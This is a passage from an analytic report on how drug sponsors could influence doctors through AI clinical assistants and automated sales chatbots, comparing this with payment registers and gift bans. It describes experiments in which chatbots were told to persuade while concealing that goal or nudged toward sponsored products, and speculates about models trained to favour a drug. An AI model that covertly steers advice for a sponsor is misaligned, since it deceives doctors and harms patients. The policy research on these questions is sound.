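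The doctors adopted poor recommendations about as readily as good ones, but they also often adjusted the poor ones by one step, such as by giving a little more fluid. These adjusted plans were much more likely to be what a panel of experts considered best. Doctors who saw a single recommendation made the best choice in 56.3% of decisions. They would have done so in 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. A choice between two brands leaves less room for such adjustments, because the doctor either prescribes the sponsor's drug or doesn't.

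*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors, who answered each question alone, then saw an AI answer with citations and could change their minds. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). The citations seemed to make a large difference, as doctors switched in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The doctors themselves rated the citations, so some may have found a source convincing because they already doubted their own answer.

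A sponsor promoting a reasonable drug could usually cite a genuine trial, so 15 in 23 (65%) may be a better guide to sponsored advice than 2 in 25 (8%). But the trial of 50 doctors described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* suggests a smaller shift, because doctors who could use the model gained only an eighth of its 16-point advantage.

The next table holds the change in advice at 12.6 points and varies the two assumptions. Each cell gives the shift in percentage points, with the relative increase from 35% in brackets.

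| Share of decisions that consult the tool | 8% pass-through | 25% pass-through | 65% pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 (0.3%) | 0.32 (0.9%) | 0.82 (2.3%) |
| 30% | 0.30 (0.9%) | 0.95 (2.7%) | 2.46 (7.0%) |
| 60% | 0.60 (1.7%) | 1.89 (5.4%) | 4.91 (14.0%) |

All of these results assume that the sponsor's material influences every relevant answer. OpenEvidence says it shows advertisements on 5% of questions and keeps them separate from the answers. If advertisements did reach the model, but only on a random 5% of questions, the 0.95-point effect would shrink to less than 0.05 points. It would shrink much less if the sponsor could choose the questions.

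A field experiment provides a check against real prescriptions, although the advice reached doctors through their patients. In a study of more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it discussed medicines but recommended diagnostic tests freely. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but the offer still reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87%, a relative drop of about 5%. Dividing 4.6 by 0.17 gives an effect of about 27 points among users.

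That is a large effect from advice nobody had paid for. But the comparison group had no chatbot, so the result includes everything else the chatbot did for patients as well as its bias against medicines. Chen and colleagues also found no change in how the same doctors treated patients without the chatbot, and the differences between groups of doctors disappeared as soon as the experiment ended.

### Why more contact does not scale up

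Software could contact doctors far more often than people can, but elasticities may not reliably predict the effect of so much extra contact. With a constant elasticity e, making contact k times as frequent multiplies prescriptions by kᵉ. If e is 0.3, roughly the average for personal selling in general, ten times the contact would about double prescriptions (10^0.3 ≈ 2). Multiplying the 900% increase in contact by 0.3 gives an even less plausible increase of 270%. The lower elasticities for sales visits to US doctors, 0.07 to 0.17, imply increases of 17% to 48% for ten times the contact.

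None of these results is reliable, because researchers estimated the elasticities from much smaller changes. In Mizik and Jacobson's data, one more visit for Drug A raised a year's visits by 4.8%. The doctors in the Chicago Booth sample received two sales calls a month for the drug. Ten times as many would be 20 a month, or about one every working day.

Doctors would run out of time long before that. According to Medical Economics' *What drug rep visits cost you*, heavy prescribers in primary care received visits from an average of 29 representatives a week in 2005 and 2006. Excluding lunches, these unscheduled visits and appointments took about an hour a week, so ten times as many would take about ten hours. Pharmaceutical Executive's *How valuable are tactical call rate goals* reports that many offices were reluctant to see more than one representative per company per month, and that free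 lunches had become too common to have a significant effect on sales.

A chatbot can wait until the doctor has a free moment, but it can't give the doctor more free time. Its messages also have diminishing returns. In the Danish study, a third visit for the same product added almost nothing, and there is little reason to expect a twentieth automated message to add more.

Competition reduces each seller's gain further. The Mount Sinai models chose among four drugs. Suppose the advertised drug's 12.6-point gain came equally from the other three, 4.2 points each. If one company's advertisement accompanied every answer, its drug would gain the full 12.6 points. If two companies each advertised on half of the answers, each would gain an average of 6.3 points across all answers from its own advertisements and lose 2.1 to the other's, a net gain of 4.2. If all four advertised equally, none would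 gain anything. Patients would still be affected, because each answer would favor the drug advertised with it.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found a similar pattern in product recommendations from three commercial models. A brand that added persuasive marketing language, such as an endorsement from an authority, gained 0.802 on the study's scale when no other brand did so. When every brand added it, the gain fell to 0.007. Brands that left it out while others used it received no recommendations, so each company had a reason to keep using it. These effects may not be the same size for drugs, and *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* warns against using figures from other industries in this way.

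### What a visit and a conversation cost

An ordinary sales call probably costs less than the $213 that Carey and colleagues estimated for a visit with a meal. Medical Economics reports that each representative called on eight to ten offices a day, or about 2,000 in a year of 220 working days. At $150,000 a year for a primary care representative, each call cost about $75, although many calls would not have reached the doctor.

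The $5 cost of an automated conversation is an assumption, but a reasonable one for an example. Computing for a few minutes of text probably costs well under a dollar, but the company also has to spend money persuading the doctor to start the conversation.

An average of 2.8 visits with meals a year costs $596. A 4% effect on 40 prescriptions is 1.6 extra prescriptions, at $373 each. At $5 each, 2.8 AI conversations would cost $14. An extra prescription would then cost about $9 if the conversations worked as well as the visits, or $88 if they worked a tenth as well. The conversations could be only about 2% as effective as the visits and still match their cost per extra prescription.

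These figures leave out the cost of building the system and checking it for medical and legal errors. If that came to $2 million, it would add $2,000 per doctor for a drug with 1,000 potential prescribers, but only $20 per doctor for a drug with 100,000. Automated representatives therefore make the most sense for drugs that many doctors could prescribe. Their low cost is a reason to expect companies to reach more doctors, but not to expect a larger effect on each doctor.

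### Reasons to expect larger effects

The greatest advantage of AI over a human representative may be timing. The effect of a representative's visit may fade before the doctor next sees a patient who needs the drug, but an AI tool can give advice at any hour, while the doctor is making the decision, as Practice Fusion's alerts did.

Software can also store every question a doctor has asked, while a representative's notes are patchy and may be lost when the representative changes jobs. The political experiments suggest that knowing more about a person makes a message only slightly more persuasive, but stored records could still help a company time its promotion. If the records showed that a doctor started several patients on blood thinners each month, the software could bring up the sponsor's drug when the next such patient came in.

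Trust could raise the pass-through rate considerably. Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment began with correct suggestions to build trust. Later, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, nearly as large a drop as among beginners. *Augmentation or erosion* cautions that the radiologists were responding to a simulated product, so the figures may not apply to real practice. But a sponsored tool could earn the same trust by giving good answers to the thousands of questions where the sponsor has no stake.

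There is also some evidence from working clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes an AI model built into the records software of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 found harmful recommendations in 115, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the clinicians' final notes. Some clinicians may have planned the same treatment without the model, and a note does not prove that the patient received it.

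### Reasons to expect smaller effects

If most of a visit's effect comes from lunch and friendship, the 4% in the first calculation is too high for AI, though nobody knows by how much.

Advice on a screen is also easy to ignore. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, even though nearly all of the model's guidance matched local guidelines. Trainee family doctors in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, often formed their own view before using AI as a second opinion. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." That may be true, although the medical residents who denied that gifts influenced them were just as confident.

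A doctor who doubts one tool's advice can ask another within seconds, and a different company's model may have a rival sponsor or none. Even the same model may give a more balanced answer to a better question. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) studied models whose instructions nudged them toward a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Starting with a short request for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models. A table makes a doubled price obvious, but it would do less to protect a doctor choosing between two drugs with similar prices and results, and the doctor would have to think of asking for it.

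Advertising had no clear effect on the three Claude models in the Mount Sinai experiment, so the first input might be near zero for a tool built on one of them. These models may still follow a sponsor's direct instructions, since Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the five models that promoted books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

### Low, middle and high cases

The table below applies both formulas to the same 1,000 doctors, who write 40,000 prescriptions a year for the drug. The advice-tool results use the 35% baseline.

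| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated representative** | | | |
| Effect on each doctor reached | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| Share of doctors reached | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Extra prescriptions a year | 40 | 480 | 2,880 |
| **Advice tool** | | | |
| Change in the tool's advice | 3 points | 12.6 points | 20 points |
| Share of decisions that consult it | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Pass-through rate | 8% | 25% | 65% |
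| Change in decisions | 0.02 points | 0.95 points | 7.8 points |
| Extra prescriptions a year | 27 | 1,080 | 8,914 |

The 4% and 8% effects come from studies of meals, and the 1% is a guess at the effect without a meal or a visitor. The 3 and 20 points are roughly the smallest changes for an OpenAI model and a Gemini model, respectively, in the Mount Sinai experiment. The pass-through rates of 8% and 65% come from Chanda and colleagues. All the reach and consultation shares are assumptions. A company could use both methods, but adding the results would count some prescriptions twice.

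The middle case is an increase of about 1% to 3%. For an individual doctor, that is at most about one extra prescription a year, which nobody would notice. The increase could still be worth a lot of money to a company selling to 100,000 doctors.

The high case for advice tools is a 22% increase. It requires an easily influenced model, heavy use, trusting doctors and no rival sponsor on the same tool, so it is unlikely for most drugs. It is still conceivable, because Grennan and colleagues estimated that meal relationships raised statin prescribing by 32%. Among decisions that consult the tool, the high case implies a shift of 13 points (20 × 0.65), well below the 34 points that an instruction to persuade added in the book experiment.

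The pass-through rate is the most valuable input to measure. With the other two advice-tool inputs at their middle values, increasing the pass-through rate from 8% to 65% raises the result from 0.3 to 2.5 points. Varying the share of decisions in which doctors consult the tool moves the result from 0.3 to 1.9, and varying the size of the shift in advice moves it from 0.2 to 1.5. The company that runs a tool can count consultations from its logs, and researchers can test the advice without involving doctors, but measuring the pass-through rate requires an experiment with doctors.

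The hospital trial with interchangeable drugs would measure the pass-through rate directly. If the tool recommended one of two such drugs at random, about 1,500 consultations would be enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points. The trial would need somewhat more consultations if each doctor contributed many of them, because one doctor's choices tend to be alike. If the estimate were 25%, the range for the middle case would narrow from 0.3–2.5 points to about 0.8–1.1.

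## Disclosure rules

A disclosure rule requires someone to reveal a payment or a persuasive purpose without forbidding it. Such a rule could reduce influence in three ways. A drug company might stop offering money that it would have to report. A doctor might turn down a lunch that colleagues could read about. A patient who learned of the payment might question the prescription. Each depends on a different party, so a public register could change what doctors do even if no patient ever read it.

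### The Massachusetts register

Massachusetts began naming doctors paid by drug and device companies four years before the federal Open Payments database, which makes it the most useful test of disclosure. From July 2009, companies had to report every payment of $50 or more and name the recipient. The state put the first data online in November 2010.

Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, compared doctors at academic hospitals in Massachusetts with similar doctors in California, Illinois, New York and Pennsylvania. They had prescriptions from 5,730 doctors for 262 drugs, covering the two years before the law took effect and the two years after. The paper's appendix gives averages for the drugs that appear in all 48 months. In Massachusetts, a doctor's monthly prescriptions for each brand-name drug fell from 1.01 to 0.94. In the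 other states they rose from 0.85 to 0.91. The difference between the two changes is

(0.94 − 1.01) − (0.91 − 0.85) = −0.13

If Massachusetts had followed the other states, its average would have been 1.07, so prescribing was about 12% lower than expected.

Chao and Larkin's main estimate is higher, a 20% drop. Their model uses a single time trend for brand-name and generic drugs, although generic prescribing was growing faster. A version with only brand-name drugs gives about 14%, which is probably fairer. The result also depends on how the model handles zeros, because in nearly 90% of the data the doctor didn't prescribe the drug that month. One version using logarithms gives a drop of only about 1%, or about 12% after leaving out drugs that a doctor hardly ever prescribed.

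The drop began before the state released any data, so patients who had looked up their doctors cannot have caused it. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors gave up payments to avoid appearing biased. An earlier draft of their paper offers some support, since doctors who accepted the most after the law did not change their prescribing, while those with few or no listed payments changed it most. But the researchers had no payment records from before the law, so they could not tell doctors who had given up payments from those who had never accepted any. If doctors who had never accepted payments also prescribed less, something other than concern about appearing biased was probably responsible.

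The same law also restricted some gifts and meals, so the whole effect cannot be credited to disclosure. Several hospitals in the study introduced their own marketing rules in these years, but adjusting for them barely changed the result.

According to the headline of UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, high-prescribing doctors were unaffected. But the published paper found that the drop in prescribing came mainly from doctors who had prescribed the most brand-name drugs before the law. In the draft, the doctors who did not change their prescribing were those who took the most money, a group that only partly overlaps with the highest prescribers.

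Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, used insurance claims to study the same law. They compared doctors in Massachusetts border counties with doctors just across the border in Connecticut, New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island. According to INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* (2020), prescriptions fell by 46% to 54% for branded statins, 50% to 56% for branded antidepressants, and 31% to 32% for branded antipsychotics.

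These figures are hard to believe as an effect of disclosure alone. Grennan and colleagues estimated that banning company meals outright would cut cardiologists' use of two branded statins by 19%, and publishing payments should not do more than stopping them. Generic prescriptions in the same classes also fell, by 25% to 33%, even though makers of generics seldom pay doctors. Guo and colleagues suspect that doctors began watching themselves for overdiagnosis. Or something unrelated may have changed on the Massachusetts side of the border. If that change reduced all prescribing by 30%, a 50% fall in branded statins would leave a further drop of about 29% (1 − 0.50/0.70) to attribute to the law.

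The two studies' results may differ partly because they covered different kinds of doctors. In their draft, Chao and Larkin point out that the border doctors were mostly in private practice and could lose patients if they appeared to be influenced by drug company payments. The hospital doctors in their own study drew salaries and got most of their patients by referral, so they had less to lose. Both studies still found a decrease, and a reduction of 10% to 15% in brand-name prescribing is a reasonable reading of the Massachusetts evidence, as long as that figure is taken to include the effect of the restrictions on gifts.

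### Whether companies paid less

Public registers seem to discourage small payments but not large ones. Chen, Levonyan and colleagues (2019), in *Mandatory Disclosure*, studied payments that 12 drug companies made to 316,622 doctors between 2009 and 2011. Most of the companies had disclosed these payments because of legal settlements, so the data also covered states with no disclosure law. In states with public registers, payments were lower among doctors who accepted less than $100 and higher among those who accepted more. After Massachusetts put its data online, payments for meals and speaking fell, while payments for consulting rose.

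Some states made companies report payments to doctors but kept the reports confidential. Payments there looked no different from those in states with no law. Companies still had to do the paperwork, so its cost does not seem to explain why small payments fell in states that made the reports public. Chen, Levonyan and colleagues conclude that doctors became less willing to accept payments that the public could see.

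Their model also explains why large payments grew. Suppose a doctor would advise a company for $1,000 if the fee stayed private, but wants $1,500 if it will be published under her name. The company will pay the extra $500 if her help brings in enough sales. It will not pay more to keep bringing lunch to a doctor whose prescriptions barely covered the cost of the visit.

Two studies of the federal law appear to conflict. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) tracked meals and travel paid for by four large drug companies. In the states around Massachusetts, which had no register until the federal one, the number of doctors receiving meals fell by an average of 888 per state relative to Massachusetts. Travel payments did not clearly change. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda,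 2021) examined payments to 50,000 doctors for 16 diabetes brands and found no significant average change, though payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily.

Cheng and colleagues compared years before the law with years after it, whereas Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of the data going online. Companies and doctors had known this was coming since data collection began, so anyone who wanted to avoid the register had already had about a year to do so. The timing was similar in Massachusetts, where doctors changed their prescribing before publication.

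Companies and doctors have been willing to continue payments on a large scale even though the payments are made public. CMS (2025) put general payments for 2024 at $3.33 billion, and the 2025 figure was 18% higher, at $3.92 billion. Two annual totals cannot show that the register failed, because payments might have grown faster without it.

The register also shows some payments poorly. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Act II of the Sunshine Act*, warned that companies would have reason to underreport and to court prescribers whom the law did not cover. Since 2021 the law has also covered nurse practitioners and physician assistants, which resolves much of the second problem. Research payments are still hard to interpret. Han (2026), in *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators*, found that 78.5% of the $33.9 billion in research payments linked to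 doctors leading studies from 2016 to 2022 went through organizations other than teaching hospitals. Companies do not have to separate a study's expenses from the doctor's own pay, so someone who finds a $500,000 research payment cannot tell how much of it the doctor kept.

### What patients know

Patients say they care about payments to doctors, but hardly any know about them. *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy* describes a survey of 1,005 US adults in which 63.5% thought it important to know whether a doctor they were choosing had accepted expensive dinners or speaking fees. Respondents were first told that such benefits could affect prescribing, which probably raised the figure.

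Kanter and colleagues surveyed the public before and after the federal data came out. *Orthopaedic Trauma Surgeons' Financial Relationships With Industry* reports that the share of patients who knew the information was public rose from 9.8% in 2014 to 12.9% in 2016. Only 3.1% knew whether their own doctor had received payments, and some of them will have learned that the doctor received nothing.

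Publishing the payments may still have affected how patients see doctors in general. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* compared states that got their first public register through the federal law with states that already had one. In the Midwest, the share of patients who rated their doctor's expertise highly fell by 11.9 percentage points relative to the comparison state. Nationally, the difference was not statistically significant. The Midwestern drop is surprisingly large given how few patients had heard of the data, so it may reflect something else that happened in the region.

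Patients would also find it hard to act on what they learned. A patient who reads that a cardiologist accepted $60 in meals cannot tell whether today's prescription is the one in a hundred that the meals changed. Changing cardiologists may not help, since most doctors accept something.

### Why the results differ

State registers had little in common beyond the name. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2025), in *From symbolism to substance*, compared their terms:

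| State | Smallest payment reported | What the public could see | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | $50 | Named recipients, online | $5,000 |
| Minnesota | $100 | Data by email request | $10,000 |
| Maine | $25 | Totals only | $1,000 plus legal fees |
| West Virginia | $100 | Totals only | None defined |

Cheng and colleagues also cite a study of Maine and West Virginia that found negligible effects on brand-name prescribing. The public reports in both states did not name anyone, so doctors had little reason to fear exposure. This agrees with the payment data, in which confidential reporting made no difference.

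Cheng and colleagues conclude that only the Massachusetts law reduced payments, cutting travel payments by 44%. They inferred this indirectly, by comparing Massachusetts with Maryland, which had no register, when the federal law took effect. Travel payments in Maryland fell by 44% relative to Massachusetts, and they took this as the reduction that Massachusetts had already achieved. But the same calculation for Minnesota gives a larger figure, 51%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Each comparison uses only two states over four years, so the study cannot show that Minnesota's law had no effect.

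The starting level of prescribing also matters. Open Payments added nurse practitioners, physician assistants and clinical nurse specialists in 2021. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 440,136 of these clinicians with physicians, whom the register already covered. The expansion was associated with a rise of 0.23 percentage points in the generic share of prescriptions, or about two more generics per 1,000.

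Even that small increase depends on the method. In the raw figures, the generic share rose slightly more among physicians than among the newly covered clinicians, who showed a relative gain only after the researchers adjusted for the groups' different trends. About 85% of these clinicians' prescriptions were already generic, which left less to change than in Massachusetts in 2009. Those who received payments averaged about $500 a year, against $2,700 for paid physicians, and the pandemic disrupted the same period.

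### When a warning makes advice worse

A register leaves patients to find the information themselves. If the adviser had to tell them face to face, many more would hear it, but laboratory experiments suggest that this could backfire.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the people they advised guessed high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

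Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave a client worse off. Suppose a client has to guess how much money is in a jar that holds $20. Without disclosure, a biased adviser says $24 and the client believes it. With disclosure, the adviser says $28, and the wary client takes off $2 and guesses $26. Chao and Larkin's draft describes the usual explanation as moral licensing, meaning that advisers feel freer to give biased advice once everyone knows about the conflict.

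Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest but could feel more obliged to follow the advice, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A patient is in much the same position when a surgeon mentions a consulting contract with a company and then recommends that company's implant.

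The main reply is that these advisers could not avoid the conflict, whereas doctors can, for example by declining a lunch. In a later experiment by Sah and Loewenstein (2014), which Chao and Larkin also describe, advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict often avoided one when the rules allowed it. The Massachusetts results are also evidence against a large licensing effect, since brand-name prescribing fell there.

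Neither reply removes the problem for doctors who keep taking the money. According to the draft, their prescribing did not fall. Large payments also rose where registers were public. Moral licensing could explain this behavior, but doctors may simply charge more when a fee will be public, which would explain the payments equally well. A register also gives a doctor less of an excuse than a spoken warning does, because the doctor knows the patient has probably never seen the register.

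The experiments suggest that a warning works best when it comes from a neutral source, reaches people before they decide and lets them say no without embarrassment. An on-screen notice can meet all three conditions. Most people would also feel less awkward doubting a chatbot than doubting their surgeon.

### Telling people what a chatbot has been instructed to do

AI disclosure can take two forms. Identity disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Intent disclosure means telling them what the AI has been instructed to persuade them of, and how. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested both in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026.

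Each participant rated one of 60 policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six turns, and rated it again. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with the most effective instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, which were to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal that goal. The instructions were the same in every conversation, and only the notice around the chat window changed.

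| Notice | Participants | Average shift toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| Identity disclosure | 494 | 13.1 points |
| Identity and intent disclosure | 497 | 6.3 points |

The identity notice was a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which participants had to view for at least ten seconds, and a banner that stayed above and below the chat. Afterwards, 97.8% remembered the notice. It changed persuasion by 0.06 points after adjusting for participants' first ratings and the topic, and the data rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

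The label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. Among those who saw no label, 98% to 99% said they had talked to one, and nearly 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

The intent notice added a highlighted box to the same card. It stated that the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's opinion, named the position it would argue for, and warned that the chatbot would not admit this during the chat. The card also quoted the instructions and listed the chatbot's methods, such as facts and expert opinions. The intent notice reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3) compared with the identity notice alone. Estimated persuasion fell on all 60 topics.

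Participants who saw the intent notice looked harder for flaws in the arguments and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they had not simply stopped listening. They judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and supported stronger penalties against it.

This agrees with the book experiment, where adding a "Sponsored" tag had no statistically significant effect. The tag revealed that someone had paid, but not that the assistant had instructions to steer the reader. The political notice was much more explicit, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that this is the reason.

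Halving the effect would substantially protect a doctor using a sponsored advice tool. If an intent notice cut the pass-through rate from 25% to 12.5%, the middle estimate for such a tool would fall from about 0.95 percentage points to 0.47. This is only an illustration, because it applies a result about opinions to prescriptions. Participants in the experiment also saw the notice only once, and a doctor who saw it 40 times a month might stop reading it.

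Disclosing persuasive intent would help least with an openly branded AI sales representative, because doctors already know why a drug company's chatbot is talking about its drug. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which disclosure added little when the persuasive purpose was obvious. Disclosure should matter most when a sponsor has influenced a general clinical assistant, because the doctor does not expect a sales pitch from it.

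The experiment did not test how a sponsor might adapt its chatbot to a disclosure, because the chatbot could not tell which notice a participant had seen. In the coin experiment, by contrast, the human advisers who exaggerated knew that the client had heard about their incentive. A company that had to show an intent notice could tell its model to expect a skeptical doctor and to win back trust first. The disclosure would also miss influence that is not in the instructions. A company could train a model to favor its drug, or give it a library of selected studies, and then truthfully publish instructions that asked only for accurate advice.

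Disclosure can also make honest persuasion less effective. A health agency that used a chatbot to encourage doctors to follow prescribing guidelines might lose half the chatbot's effect by explaining what it was doing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise this problem for governments and other institutions that want to inform the public.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, two days after the experiment ended. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. The law leaves the design of the notice to the provider. Other parts of the article cover the marking of AI-generated content, including deepfakes.

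A sponsored clinical assistant could therefore meet this requirement with a line reading "You are chatting with an AI". The experiment tested a much more prominent disclosure, and its results suggest that this line would do almost nothing to weaken the assistant's influence. Regulators cannot rely on this part of the law to protect people's judgment from persuasive chatbots.

Identity disclosure is still useful where people might mistake an AI for a human. A doctor who gets a friendly phone call from a synthetic voice may think a human representative has taken the trouble to call. Almost nobody in the experiment made that mistake, so it can't show how a notice would affect people who do.

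Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900. Those rules, which do not apply to AI chatbots, require advertisements to be labeled as such and to name their sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to choose its audience, it must also explain the main criteria. A similar rule for clinical software could require a tool to display the sponsor's name, the drug it was instructed to favor and the information about the doctor or patient that triggered the message, none of which Practice Fusion's opioid alert showed to doctors.

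A company willing to hide a kickback would also be willing to write a misleading disclosure notice, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### Whether a free AI tool counts as a payment

US law on payments to doctors predates AI tools. CMS requires reports of these payments, mainly from drug and device manufacturers, and does not appear to have published a ruling on free AI tools. How the existing rules apply probably depends on who provides the tool and who pays for it.

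If a drug company bought a doctor a $20-a-month subscription to an AI clinical assistant, the case for reporting it would be strong. The company is a reporting entity, the doctor receives a service with a market price, and $240 a year is well above the reporting thresholds. The case should be just as strong if the company paid the software maker instead of the doctor but chose which doctors would benefit, because the thresholds also count value that CMS describes as "designated on behalf of" a recipient.

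OpenEvidence, an assistant funded by advertising, does not make drugs, so it is probably not a reporting entity, and its advertisers give nothing directly to any particular doctor. On this reading, the advertising would not appear in a doctor's Open Payments record. The sponsors of Practice Fusion's alerts also paid the software company, so those payments would probably not have appeared under any doctor's name either.

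Even if regulators decided that advertisers were giving doctors something of value, the amounts might be too small to report. If a company spent $1 million to influence a software tool that 100,000 doctors used, that would be $10 per doctor, below the $13.82 threshold for a single item. The company might not have to report that spending, even though a representative has to report a $15 lunch for one doctor.

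An automated sales representative would appear even less in disclosure records, because it brings no food to report. If companies replaced lunches with AI conversations, the published payments would fall while the promotion continued. Researchers would also lose the meal records that most of the recent studies of drug marketing relied on.

A bill introduced in February 2025 by Senators Richard Durbin and Roger Marshall, S. 652, would extend the register to intermediaries. *Protecting Patients from Deceptive Drug Advertisements* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2025) explains that the bill would make drug companies report their payments to telehealth companies and social media influencers, and make telehealth companies report what they pay influencers. The newsletter's account does not mention AI tools, but the bill is a useful model because it covers payments to intermediaries between the company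 and the patient. Congress could add companies whose software advises clinicians.

A register of payments to software companies would probably not work the way the Massachusetts one seems to have. Doctors there appear to have turned down small payments because their names would be published. An entry showing that a drug company had paid a software firm $1 million would not embarrass any doctor. A hospital choosing between two AI assistants could still find the entry useful, because it has the staff to look it up and the bargaining power to ask what the money bought.

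## Limits on gifts, visits and advertising

Conflict-of-interest policies go further than disclosure rules by limiting or banning gifts, payments or sales contact. Many US academic medical centers (hospitals attached to medical schools) began adopting them in the 2000s, and some states passed similar laws.

### Nineteen academic medical centers

*Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) compared 2,126 doctors at 19 academic medical centers with 24,593 similar doctors who were not covered by a policy on drug company sales visits. The centers, in five large states, introduced their policies at different times between 2006 and 2012. The data covered 16.1 million prescriptions for cholesterol, acid reflux, diabetes, blood pressure, insomnia, attention deficit disorder, depression and psychosis.

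Before the policies, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. Afterward, its share fell by 1.67 percentage points compared with the matched doctors (confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), a relative drop of 8.7%. Drugs without sales visits started at 14.2% and gained 0.84 points.

In I.M. Matters (2017), the drop was 0.84 to 2.32 points for depression, blood pressure and cholesterol drugs, but diabetes drugs and antipsychotics showed no significant change.

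An earlier study also found little effect on antipsychotics. Anderson, Huskamp and colleagues (2015), in *Antipsychotic prescribing*, followed 2,464 psychiatrists at 101 academic centers. They counted a center as strict if it met at least seven of nine recommendations from the Association of American Medical Colleges. Psychiatrists at strict centers were slightly less likely to prescribe heavily promoted antipsychotics (odds ratio 0.95), a drop of roughly one percentage point from a starting share of about 64%. They became more likely to prescribe new or reformulated antipsychotics (odds ratio 1.39), the opposite of the policies' purpose. The study's measure of strictness did not capture how firmly centers applied their written policies, which may partly explain the results.

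### Gift bans, access limits and penalties

Larkin and colleagues looked at whether each center regulated gifts, restricted representatives' access to its buildings and had an explicit way of enforcing its rules. Eleven centers had all three measures, and prescribing changed significantly at eight of them. It changed significantly at only one of the eight centers that lacked at least one measure. If the measures made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Some of the difference could still be due to size, because a center with more doctors is more likely to produce a significant result from the same effect.

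The strictest centers kept representatives out of patient care areas and made them register and complete training. According to NIMH's *Prescribing Patterns Change Following Direct Marketing Restrictions*, these centers also had penalties for representatives and doctors who broke the rules.

The study cannot show which of the three features mattered most, because the strict centers had all of them. Larkin emphasizes gifts, noting in Rea (2017), *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps’ Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*, that no center banned visits completely and that the most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts. But if gift bans were that common, some of the eight weaker centers probably had one too, and prescribing hardly changed there. The evidence favors a gift ban combined with access limits and penalties over a gift ban alone.

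Doctors also have to know the rules. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest* reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their own institution's policy.

Rules about what representatives say are harder to enforce than rules about what they bring, because a hospital can easily see that a representative has brought lunch but would need someone in the room to check the sales pitch. In 2004 France introduced a charter that required representatives to give doctors approved product information. Brax and colleagues cite a report by the French National Authority for Health that found the charter ineffective and difficult to supervise.

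### Medical schools and state laws

Gift rules during training may influence doctors for years. *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing* (King, Essick and colleagues, 2013) examined 14 US medical schools that had restricted gifts by 2004. It compared doctors who graduated under the rules with those who graduated from the same schools two years before the rules began. Graduates of 20 schools that adopted rules only in 2008 served as a control for general trends. The study measured how often each group prescribed three new psychiatric drugs in 2008 and 2009.

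The stimulant Vyvanse made up 5.9% of stimulant prescriptions among doctors trained under the rules and 7.4% among the earlier graduates. At the comparison schools, the figures were 9.1% for later graduates and 8.3% for earlier ones. The difference between the two changes is

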